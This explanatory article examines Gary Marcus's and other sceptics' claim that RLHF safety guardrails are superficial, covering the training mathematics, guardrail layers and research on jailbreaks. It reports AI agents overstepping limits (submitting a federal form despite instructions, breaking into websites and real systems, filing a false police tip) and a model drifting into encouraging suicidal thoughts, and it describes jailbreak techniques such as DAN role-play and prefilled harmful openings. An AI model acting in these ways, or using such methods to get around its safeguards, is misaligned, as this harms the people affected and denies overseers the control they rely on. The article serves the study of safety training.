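# Gary Marcus and other deep-learning sceptics on RLHF guardrails as superficial patches

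## What does RLHF do to a language model, and what counts as a guardrail?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he has argued that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests puts a thin patch on a system that does not understand what it is refusing. He and other sceptics of deep learning, the neural-network method used to build these models, cite as proof the tricks users have found to get around the refusals.

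In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training Marcus has in mind, a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate higher. "Guardrail" is the usual word for anything meant to stop harmful output. It covers more than RLHF, so a failed guardrail is not always a failure of RLHF.

### The base model

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. In this first phase, called pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article, code or a forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explain why companies that want an assistant begin with a predictor. Accurate prediction requires much more than grammar. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the network needs the procedure for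 long multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague has asked him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some model of what both people want and know.

The same breadth makes base models hazardous. A good predictor continues a racist forum thread with more racism, because that is what usually follows in such threads. Yung-Chen Tang, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that models pick up hate speech and misinformation from the training text along with useful knowledge. The prediction task does not penalise harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) says that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

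Some developers try to remove dangerous material from the pre-training text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to an international scientific review of AI risks, judge that such filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Finding every harmful passage in so much text is difficult, and much of the knowledge also has legitimate uses; for example, a model that writes good code can also write cyberattacks. Much of this material therefore stays in, and developers rely on post-training, which is all the training after text prediction that turns a base model into an assistant, to govern what the model does with it.

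A base model can act as a crude assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model responded in the same way. It was still predicting text, and the samples had only changed which continuation was most likely. Post-training goes further by changing the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output.

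### How RLHF works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the version that became standard for chatbots to turn GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

The contractors first wrote model answers to a range of requests. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The model was still learning to predict the next word, as it had in its original training, but from better examples.

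Next came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On these pairs the team fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Fitting it means adjusting the network until the following quantity is as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

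−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. Applied to the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, it gives the predicted probability that the person would choose as they did. If the scores are equal, the prediction is even and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest push where the prediction was most wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so r has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

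Harm affects the reward score only through the contractors' rankings, which are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they hadn't been trained on about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

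In the last step the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to make this as large as possible:

expected r(answer) − β × KL( trained model ‖ starting model )

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. On its own, it would push the model towards whatever text the reward model scores highest. But the scores are reliable only for the kinds of answers that people compared, and strange texts unlike those may score well even though nobody would want them. Researchers call a model's drift towards such texts over-optimisation.

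The second term limits that drift. The web edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. It is zero when the two are identical. In practice, the trainer samples an answer from the model in training and compares the probabilities that this model and the starting model assign to it. The starting model is the one that has already learned from the demonstrations, not the raw base model. An answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.3β, and one that has become a hundred times as likely incurs about 4.6β, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The model therefore stays near its starting point except where moving away raises the reward by more than the penalty.

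In a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the best possible solution to this trade-off. For any prompt, it gives each answer

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one.

As a made-up example, suppose that the starting model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time and complies otherwise, and that refusing scores three points higher than complying. With β at 1, the ideal trained model refuses 69% of the time. With β at 0.5, it refuses 98% of the time. The objective reweights the answers the starting model could already give, so compliance never reaches zero as long as the scores are finite, and an answer that the starting model could never have given stays impossible however high its score.

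That mathematics describes an ideal solution for one prompt at a time. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some requests changes its answers to others, and experiments are needed to show whether users can still elicit dangerous behaviour. InstructGPT gave early evidence that the effects of training extend beyond the cases in the training set. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code, which was also rare in the data.

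InstructGPT was only modestly less harmful than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, and did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. These results are weak evidence of what RLHF can do for safety, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. Developers began training models systematically to refuse requests only after this.

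### Three layers of guardrail

A chatbot's refusal of a request may come from the model's training, from instructions the developer placed before the conversation, or from a separate program. In public debate, people call all of these "guardrails".

The guardrail that RLHF produces is trained-in refusal. It is stored in the model's parameters, so any downloaded copy of the model includes it.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The model processes both as input. A system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. RLHF makes system prompts work better. InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, followed explicit constraints in its instructions more often than GPT-3 did.

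An external filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or answers and can block them. It does not depend on RLHF of the chatbot, so it can stop a harmful answer even from a model that has no tendency to refuse.

Developers combine these on purpose. Bengio and colleagues compare the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, stacked in the hope that their holes do not line up. Training methods such as RLHF form the first slice, and classifiers that screen outputs belong to the second. Next comes monitoring after release, and last is society's general ability to absorb harm. They use "guardrails" more narrowly than the public does, applying it to the second slice and not to the training. The potential harms have become more serious since InstructGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models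 in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The layers matter to the sceptics' argument in two ways. If a commercial chatbot gives a harmful answer, every layer in that answer's path has failed, including the refusal behaviour trained into the model. But when the chatbot blocks a request, an outsider often cannot tell which layer blocked it. A company can cut the number of harmful answers by adding a filter, without changing the model.

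### Post-training in 2026

The 2022 method is now one of several used in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe post-training at Anthropic in general terms, as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. The choice of which responses to reinforce no longer has to be based on human rankings.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human ratings of harmfulness with those of a model that judges answers against a written set of principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a model to reason about safety rules while it composes an answer, as Tang describes. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks on their own model and then train it to refuse them. This is the current method closest to patching in the everyday sense, although researchers hope the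 model will also resist attacks they have not thought of. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that the techniques had improved but that attackers still routinely devised new attacks that worked.

The largest change to post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has little to do with manners or safety. It replaces the reward model with a program that checks results, for instance by testing whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. The rest of the training loop is the same. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of the gains in AI capability to techniques applied after initial training. Because post-training now builds skills as well as shaping behaviour, it is harder to describe as a superficial layer over a finished base model.

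The penalty term is also used less than it was. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) leave it out. The makers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, removed it to speed up learning, the Kimi models do without it, and Lambert's own team set its weight, β, to zero for an agent that works in a computer terminal. Much of today's training therefore does not fit the argument that post-training must be shallow because a formula ties the model to its starting point. The argument still has some support, because Lambert cites a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when a new task can be solved in many ways, reinforcement learning tends towards solutions that stay close to the original model. This happens because the model is trained on its own answers, with or without a penalty.

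"RLHF" has become loose shorthand for all post-training. Lambert calls it a "technical and storytelling tool", and in public argument people usually use the term in its storytelling sense. A critic who calls RLHF superficial may mean the ranking procedure of 2022 or everything companies now do to a base model, and evidence against the first is not necessarily evidence against the second.

### Jailbreaks

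A jailbreak is an input, either a single message or a long conversation, that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. The attacker is normally the user. Bengio and colleagues use a similar term, "prompt injection", for inputs "designed to circumvent safeguards". Many security researchers reserve "prompt injection" for instructions that a third party hides in a web page or email that the model reads on a user's behalf.

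A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most forbidden requests. It exposes a weakness in the guardrail as a whole, and attackers can reuse it instead of finding a new technique for every question. An ordinary jailbreak may exploit a quirk of wording on one topic, which the developer may be able to fix without changing the rest of the guardrail.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, because a guardrail that stops most single attempts can fail against a user who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues found that prompt injection attackers given ten tries still got through about half the time, based on AI developers' figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

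Further training that removes a model's refusals differs from a jailbreak because it changes the model's parameters rather than its input. Tang notes that even well-meant training for a specialised task can disturb safety behaviour learned earlier.

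## What has Marcus argued about guardrails, and which sceptics agree?

Marcus compared safety measures to Band-Aids a year before ChatGPT came out, and he has made much the same complaint about most major chatbots since. The failures he cites come from different layers of guardrail. His explanation has also changed, from a lack of understanding in 2021 to mainly unreliability by the autumn of 2026.

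### From GPT-3 to Gemini

In a November 2021 interview for Carnegie Council, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus predicted that GPT-3's toxic output was "never going to be solved" and complained that "almost all the effort is on Band-Aids." He blamed the architecture. A programmer can ask a database for every record with a given ZIP code because the database stores ZIP codes as separate items. GPT-3 stores nothing comparable for mean-spiritedness, so nobody can order it to leave out mean-spirited answers. In one trial of GPT-3 as a suicide-prevention counsellor, the user asked whether suicide was a good idea, and it answered "I think you should". Ordinary software would run a validity check before sending such a reply, but Marcus saw no way to build one for GPT-3.

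GPT-3 was a base model with no trained-in refusals, so none failed in that exchange. OpenAI weakened Marcus's case within months with InstructGPT, which followed instructions better and was modestly less toxic. External filters are also a kind of validity check, although many are themselves statistical models.

ChatGPT was trained to refuse some requests. In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, published in February 2023, Marcus granted that it behaved far better than Galactica, a model that Meta had withdrawn within days of release. He credited the guardrails, but called them "nothing more than lipstick on an amoral pig". In his view, ChatGPT's answers depended on how the words of a request matched words in the text used to train the language model and the text used for reinforcement learning. Correspondents had sent him violent outputs, conspiracy theories about politicians, and vaccine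 misinformation that cited invented studies. One way to get around the guardrails was to have ChatGPT play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Marcus expected OpenAI to fix the examples he printed and users to find others soon, "because the patches are invariably superficial". The guardrail that failed was chiefly RLHF, which he described as the only thing keeping ChatGPT from being worse, though OpenAI had disclosed so little about its system that he could not be sure what other safeguards it had.

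Later that month, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told users it loved them and encouraged them to divorce, apparently without any jailbreak. In a post reprinted by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Marcus discussed four possible explanations from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have released a new model with no guardrails, decided its filter was too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off to learn what could go wrong, or relied on prompt instructions to restrain the chatbot. Marcus added a fifth possibility, that Microsoft had applied an older model's RLHF to a newer model and it had not worked.

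Marcus wrote that reinforcement learning is "notoriously finicky". His example was DQN, a DeepMind system that set records on Atari games and then broke down under small changes, such as moving the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels. Bing's failure had five possible causes, so outsiders could not tell which layer had failed, or whether Microsoft had switched it on. The Breakout comparison is also limited, because DQN learned each game from scratch, whereas RLHF adjusts a model that already has broad knowledge, and InstructGPT's training sometimes carried over to other languages.

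A year later Google's Gemini generated pictures of popes who never existed and of an inaccurate moon-landing crew, and it refused some harmless requests. In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Marcus rejected the charge of political bias and blamed "lousy software". He credited Google with trying to correct the underrepresentation of minorities by image generators. But he argued that a sensible system would distinguish a request for the Apollo 11 crew from a request for pictures of astronauts today. He hoped to live to see an AI deeper than "mere stochastic mimicry plus Band-Aids". The fault could have been in the training or in hidden instructions that altered users' prompts. Marcus raised the second possibility but could not settle it.

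### Claude and the agents

Marcus (2025) pointed out in *LLMs* that Anthropic's system prompt told its model Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, yet users could coax it into helping "with a bit of jailbreaking". He concluded that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them". Both the system prompt and the trained-in refusals failed in this case. His further claim that the problem was not getting better is harder to defend, because Bengio and colleagues judged in the same year that defences had improved, even though attackers kept finding ways through.

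By 2026 Marcus was worrying less about what chatbots say and more about what agents do. In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott until developers could make their systems trustworthy. Marcus did not tie the boycott to any particular guardrail. He objected that companies had given internet access to systems whose problem was being "too unreliable", not "too smart", and that the companies admitted having no plan to fix this.

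A month later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) asked the US government to remove such agents from sale, "just like a car with defective brakes". Anthropic had just disclosed new incidents involving its agents. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that they had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that this happened during testing. An explicit instruction failed to prevent the form submission, but it is less clear which layer should have stopped the other two actions.

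More is known about Anthropic's earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company deliberately ran the models without their cyber safeguards, and that an error in an outside firm's test environment let three of the break-ins reach the internet. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, also blames flawed reasoning by the models. With the safeguards off and the test's containment faulty, only the models' own trained-in judgement remained to prevent the break-ins, and it failed too.

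These incidents support Marcus's case for caution better than they support his diagnosis. In the recall post, he quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, on how the industry still runs its safety work too much like a start-up. A company could address that complaint through better management, without replacing its language models. Marcus himself sees value in additional layers. In *Red Alert* (2026), he objected to an OpenAI technique that would make models harder to monitor, because better monitoring might have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

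### The argument, step by step

Put together, the posts up to 2025 contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model matches patterns in text and does not understand what the text is about.
2. When developers train it to refuse, it therefore learns which wordings to refuse, not what harm is.
3. People can always come up with new wordings.
4. Each repair therefore covers only cases like those that prompted it, and the patching never ends.

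Marcus (2025) supports the first premise in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs* by citing work on "semantic leakage" by a University of Washington team under Hila Gonen and Noah Smith. If a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, a model is more likely than chance to give his job as school bus driver. Yellow and school buses often occur together in text, but the man's liking for yellow is no evidence of his job. Marcus calls this "statistics without comprehension".

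In the same post he cites experiments by the safety researcher Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model on outdated names for birds and found that it began to state other facts as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marcus counts this as part of an "endless list of vulnerabilities". But the result fits the second premise poorly. If a little training on bird names changes what a model says about the telegraph, then training can affect far more than the wordings it covers, and the problem is that nobody chose those wider effects.

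The third premise is the strongest. In *an unending array of jailbreaking*, a 2024 post about a newly published attack, Marcus wrote that "the attack surface appears to be infinite" and that, although developers patch some attacks, more will very likely follow. Many security specialists would agree. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proposal by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, for constant attack-testing and updates, along with plans to limit the damage when a guardrail fails.

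But the failure rate can fall to a low level even if attackers never run out of new wordings. If training covers more ways of asking for the same thing, attackers need more time and skill to find one that works. To get from the third step to "invariably superficial", Marcus needs the second premise, that refusals do not carry over from one wording to another, which has to be tested by experiment.

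The argument also implies that a model, because it reacts to wording, will comply with dangerous requests phrased in harmless-looking words and refuse harmless requests that contain alarming ones. Marcus has examples of both, from DAN to Gemini. These examples alone show only that the guardrails are inaccurate, since any imperfect filter, including a human moderator, makes both kinds of error. Errors that change with the wording while the harm stays the same would be stronger evidence for his view.

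### Scott Alexander's objection

The best-known reply to Marcus is about reasoning, but it also applies to guardrails. In 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, pointed out that the flaws Marcus lists tend to disappear in the next model. He had found that a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered four of six prompts that the original had got wrong.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that each model was more likely to answer correctly than the last, but insisted that there had been "zero qualitative change". He argued that developers had fixed individual examples but not the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world. He also rightly objected that Alexander had retested only questions the old version had got wrong, so his test could not reveal any that only the new version got wrong. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus,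 ran the full set and found a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures if they had a day with GPT-4.

Alexander declined the bet on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he expected them to win it. He argued that finding failures does not show that a method has reached a dead end when each larger model fails less than the last. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a model of the world. He was close to 50-50 on the theory that enough pattern-matching becomes understanding, and complained that Marcus wrote as if someone had already refuted it. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

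Events have supported Alexander's view on reasoning, but Marcus has the stronger position on guardrails, because attackers adapt and test questions don't. A 99% success rate is impressive on reasoning problems, but a guardrail with that rate may be useless against someone who can try a few hundred times and share what works.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

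This refutes the premise that models only match text, because nobody had written the proof down before and Claude had no text to match. An argument of that length, drawing on much of the number theory of the past fifty years, has to be coherent in its logic as well as its wording.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputed what it means. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it depended on Lean and mathlib, symbolic tools of the kind Marcus favours. People had spent years building mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

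Torres also notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, which weakens the point about guidance. Lean doesn't support the premise either, because a proof checker rejects wrong steps but somebody or something still has to find the right ones. Marcus's remark that mathematics is unusually easy to verify is stronger, and it matters for guardrails because no program can certify that an answer is harmless in the way Lean certifies a proof. Claude's success in number theory shows that a model can do much more than match text, but it doesn't show whether a model uses that ability when it decides whether to refuse.

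Marcus now bases his case on the unreliability of guardrails, and much of it holds up. A guardrail that fails once in 100,000 requests would fail a hundred times a day on a service that handles ten million requests daily, however well the model understands ethics. If a single failure could be catastrophic, that is a reason to keep the model away from dangerous tools.

The word "superficial" is unjustified. Failures alone do not show that understanding is missing, since people who fully understand harm still fall for confidence tricks. The "never" is also unjustified, because unreliability comes in degrees and nothing in the idea itself prevents the failure rate from falling low enough for a given use.

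### Marcus's remedy

In the June 2025 post, Marcus called for alternatives that are nearly as powerful as language models but easier to inspect and instruct. In the boycott post, he urged developers to "make determinism the central mission" unless they can make language models reliable. He prefers neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, which use explicit rules and data structures that a programmer can read.

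He believes part of this has already arrived. In April 2026, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* examined leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus found a 3,167-line program at its centre with 486 branch points, a large set of if-then rules inside a deterministic loop. He took this as vindication, since Anthropic had turned to classical AI where it needed exact results. The next day, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* added that the approach was "not a panacea" and only a starting point.

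Marcus was right to add that. By his definition, the leading agents were partly symbolic in April, yet by October he wanted internet-connected agents off the market. Rules can control which files an agent opens or which websites it visits, but writing an if-then rule for "harmful" is much harder because harm depends on context, as Marcus showed with Gemini.

Determinism is also different from reliability. A developer can set a language model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, and a jailbreak that works on it will then work every time. Marcus observes that no search engine or route planner has unexpectedly hacked a website, but these programs do narrow jobs and have little power to act, which may explain their good record better than determinism does. A rule that people can read and that holds whatever the user types would help. Developers can already write such a rule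 to limit an agent's permissions, but nobody has shown how to write one that covers harm in general.

### LeCun, Arvan and the neurosymbolic researchers

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, favours a remedy close to Marcus's. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) proposes the neurosymbolic approach as an answer to unreliable AI, and "alignment via knowledge sharing" in place of alignment by reinforcement learning. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has worked on combining neural and symbolic methods in his OpenCog project since long before ChatGPT. Guardrails are a side issue for Goertzel, whose main aim is general intelligence.

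Yann LeCun shares Marcus's low opinion of fine-tuning and little else. He is one of the pioneers of deep learning and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and declared that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He offered a calculation. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

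(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 5,000-token answer less than 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from an error. The second assumption is false for models that check and revise their work. If the formula held for them, a proof of 17 million lines would be practically impossible.

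LeCun proposes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty. Part of the penalty measures distance from the goal. The rest comes from "guardrail objectives", fixed terms that penalise dangerous outcomes at every step and that no user can change. This is a much deeper guardrail than a trained-in refusal, because it is applied each time the system acts. But someone still has to specify the dangerous outcomes, and the planner will tend to find dangerous actions that the penalty terms wrongly score as safe. RLHF's reward model has the same weakness. LeCun is far more relaxed about the outcome than Marcus is. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he compared the safety of future systems to that of jetliners, while admitting that the design of such objectives and guardrails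 remains unsolved.

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, would not accept LeCun's confidence or Gary Marcus's remedy. In an early 2025 opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he calls alignment a "fool's errand". He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over them, and then lie. The results of every test researchers can run before that moment fit both rules equally well. Since infinitely many misaligned rules fit any finite set of test results, Arvan concludes that testing can never verify alignment and can at best create an illusion of safety. He applies the same argument to attempts to infer a model's goals from its internal workings.

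The logic is sound, but it applies to every inference from past to future. No amount of good conduct proves that a colleague is honest, yet employers can still judge whom to trust because some explanations of that conduct are much more probable than others. Arvan does not show that the treacherous rule is probable. He proposes deterring AI systems as societies deter people, through policing, military force and social incentives, but this also depends on inferring future behaviour from past behaviour.

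Arvan also describes models that reason strategically and hide their aims, so on his account a model that resists every jailbreak may still act on those aims later. Marcus, by contrast, denies that models have intentions at all, and takes a jailbreak to show that a system has no values.

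## Do jailbreaks show that safety training stays on the surface?

Marcus's word "superficial" combines three separate claims: that refusals fail when a request comes in an unusual form, that safety training changed little inside the model, and that the model doesn't understand harm. On its own, a successful jailbreak proves only that refusals can fail, because the same failure could come from a model that training barely changed, a heavily changed model with a gap in its training, or a model that detects the harm and helps anyway. Telling these apart requires measuring the model's probabilities and internal activity.

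### How a suppressed answer comes back

Lambert's formula for the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. It also shows how a jailbreak can bring back a suppressed answer. Suppose a starting model answers a certain request harmfully 20% of the time and safely 80% of the time, the safe answer earns a reward four points higher, and β is 1. The safe answer's weight becomes 0.8 × e⁴, or about 43.7, against 0.2 for the harmful one. After rescaling, the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.5%, but someone who asks 200 times still has a 60% chance of getting it at least once.

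If someone words the request so oddly that the learned reward gap no longer applies, both answers get the same multiplier, the rescaling cancels it, and the probability of the harmful answer returns to 20%. If the odd wording only halves the gap, the probability is 3.3%. Stronger training on ordinary wordings doesn't help when the gap doesn't apply at all. With a gap of ten points, the probability of the harmful answer falls to about one in 90,000 for ordinary wordings but is still 20% for the odd wording that avoids the gap.

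How many jailbreaks work on a real network depends on how its safety training generalises. A model that had memorised a list of bad wordings would be vulnerable to many, while a model with a good but imperfect notion of harm would be vulnerable to few. A single successful jailbreak is not enough to tell which kind of model it is.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove a more general result. They divide a request into a concept (what the user wants to know about) and a query (the way of asking), and let the attacker change only the query. They assume that the concept alone settles which answers are possible, that safety training leaves harmful answers among them, and that rewording can shift the model's answer probabilities by up to a distance ε. The model counts as jailbroken once harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p, at which point an attacker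 needs about 1/p attempts to get one. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, and a rises with the number of harmful ones among them. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum in brackets into a number between 0 and 1. The factor γ measures how much training has concentrated the model's behaviour in the region where a shift of ε cannot undo its safety. There are usually many more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can match with safe ones, which pushes Φ towards 1.

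Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but whether it shows this depends on γ. If Φ is 0.99, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time when γ is 1, but when γ is 100 the lower bound is zero and the theorem gives no information. The theorem also assumes that wording can move the model by ε, which better training might reduce. The proof doesn't depend on whether the model understands harm, so it would apply equally to a system that understood harm perfectly but assigned a small probability to harmful answers.

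Su and colleagues partly blame the KL penalty for keeping harmful answers possible. For harmful requests, they changed the penalty to pull the model towards the starting model's response to a safer version of the request. The average success rate of attacks fell from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. The gain is modest, so the penalty is probably only part of the problem.

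### How deep refusal training goes

The best evidence that safety training changes little comes from safety researchers, some of whom also speak of "bandaids". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama opened its answer with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. The team then gave the base models, which had had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. Those few words were enough to make the base models look fairly safe. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the words, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma.

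Qi and colleagues also found that, in harmful answers, the trained models' predictions differed greatly from the base models' for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the team supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

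Their explanation lies in the training data. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the later parts of a harmful answer rarely appear, so the reward model rarely penalises them. This would happen with or without the penalty that Su and colleagues blame.

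These results support the sceptics' view of the models of the time. They don't show that shallowness is built into language models, because the same team reduced it by training Llama on 256 extra examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. The model's failure rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57% to 4.5% when they supplied forty. Its general usefulness barely changed.

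The repair also worked against attacks that the new examples did not include. On the same instructions, the success rate of one such attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of another fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. By Marcus's argument, a repair should cover only cases like those that prompted it, but this one covered more. The repair gave much less protection against someone who deliberately retrained the model on harmful examples.

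Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a method that introduces training examples in stages with a standard form of preference training. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over a whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. "A few tokens deep" fairly described some models in 2024, but the depth depended on how developers trained them.

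### The Assistant Axis

Qi and colleagues measured what models were likely to write, while a 2026 study from Anthropic looked at the activity inside them. Post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a language model can play, and the researchers wanted to know how firmly the model stays in that role. They had three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters and recorded the internal activity for each. This activity differed most along a single direction, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The researchers named this direction the Assistant Axis.

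The axis looked very similar in the base models tested, so post-training had not created it. This favours the view that training leaves much of a model's internal organisation in place. The trained models were also "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when discussing coding but drifted away, without any attack, when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one of these conversations, Llama gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Models rarely complied with harmful requests when they were near the Assistant end of the axis, but often did when playing some of the characters far from it.

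To correct the drift, the researchers then measured the normal range of activity along the axis and pulled the model back whenever it left that range. This cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by roughly half without lowering scores on tests of ability. A related method, which constantly pushed the model towards the Assistant, also significantly reduced harmful responses across 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm.

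A single adjustment that refers to no particular topic reduced harmful responses across many topics, which would be unexpected if refusals were a collection of separate patches. But about half of the harmful responses remained, and the jailbreaks tested all worked by getting the model to play another character, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of jailbreak.

### Can a model register harm and still help?

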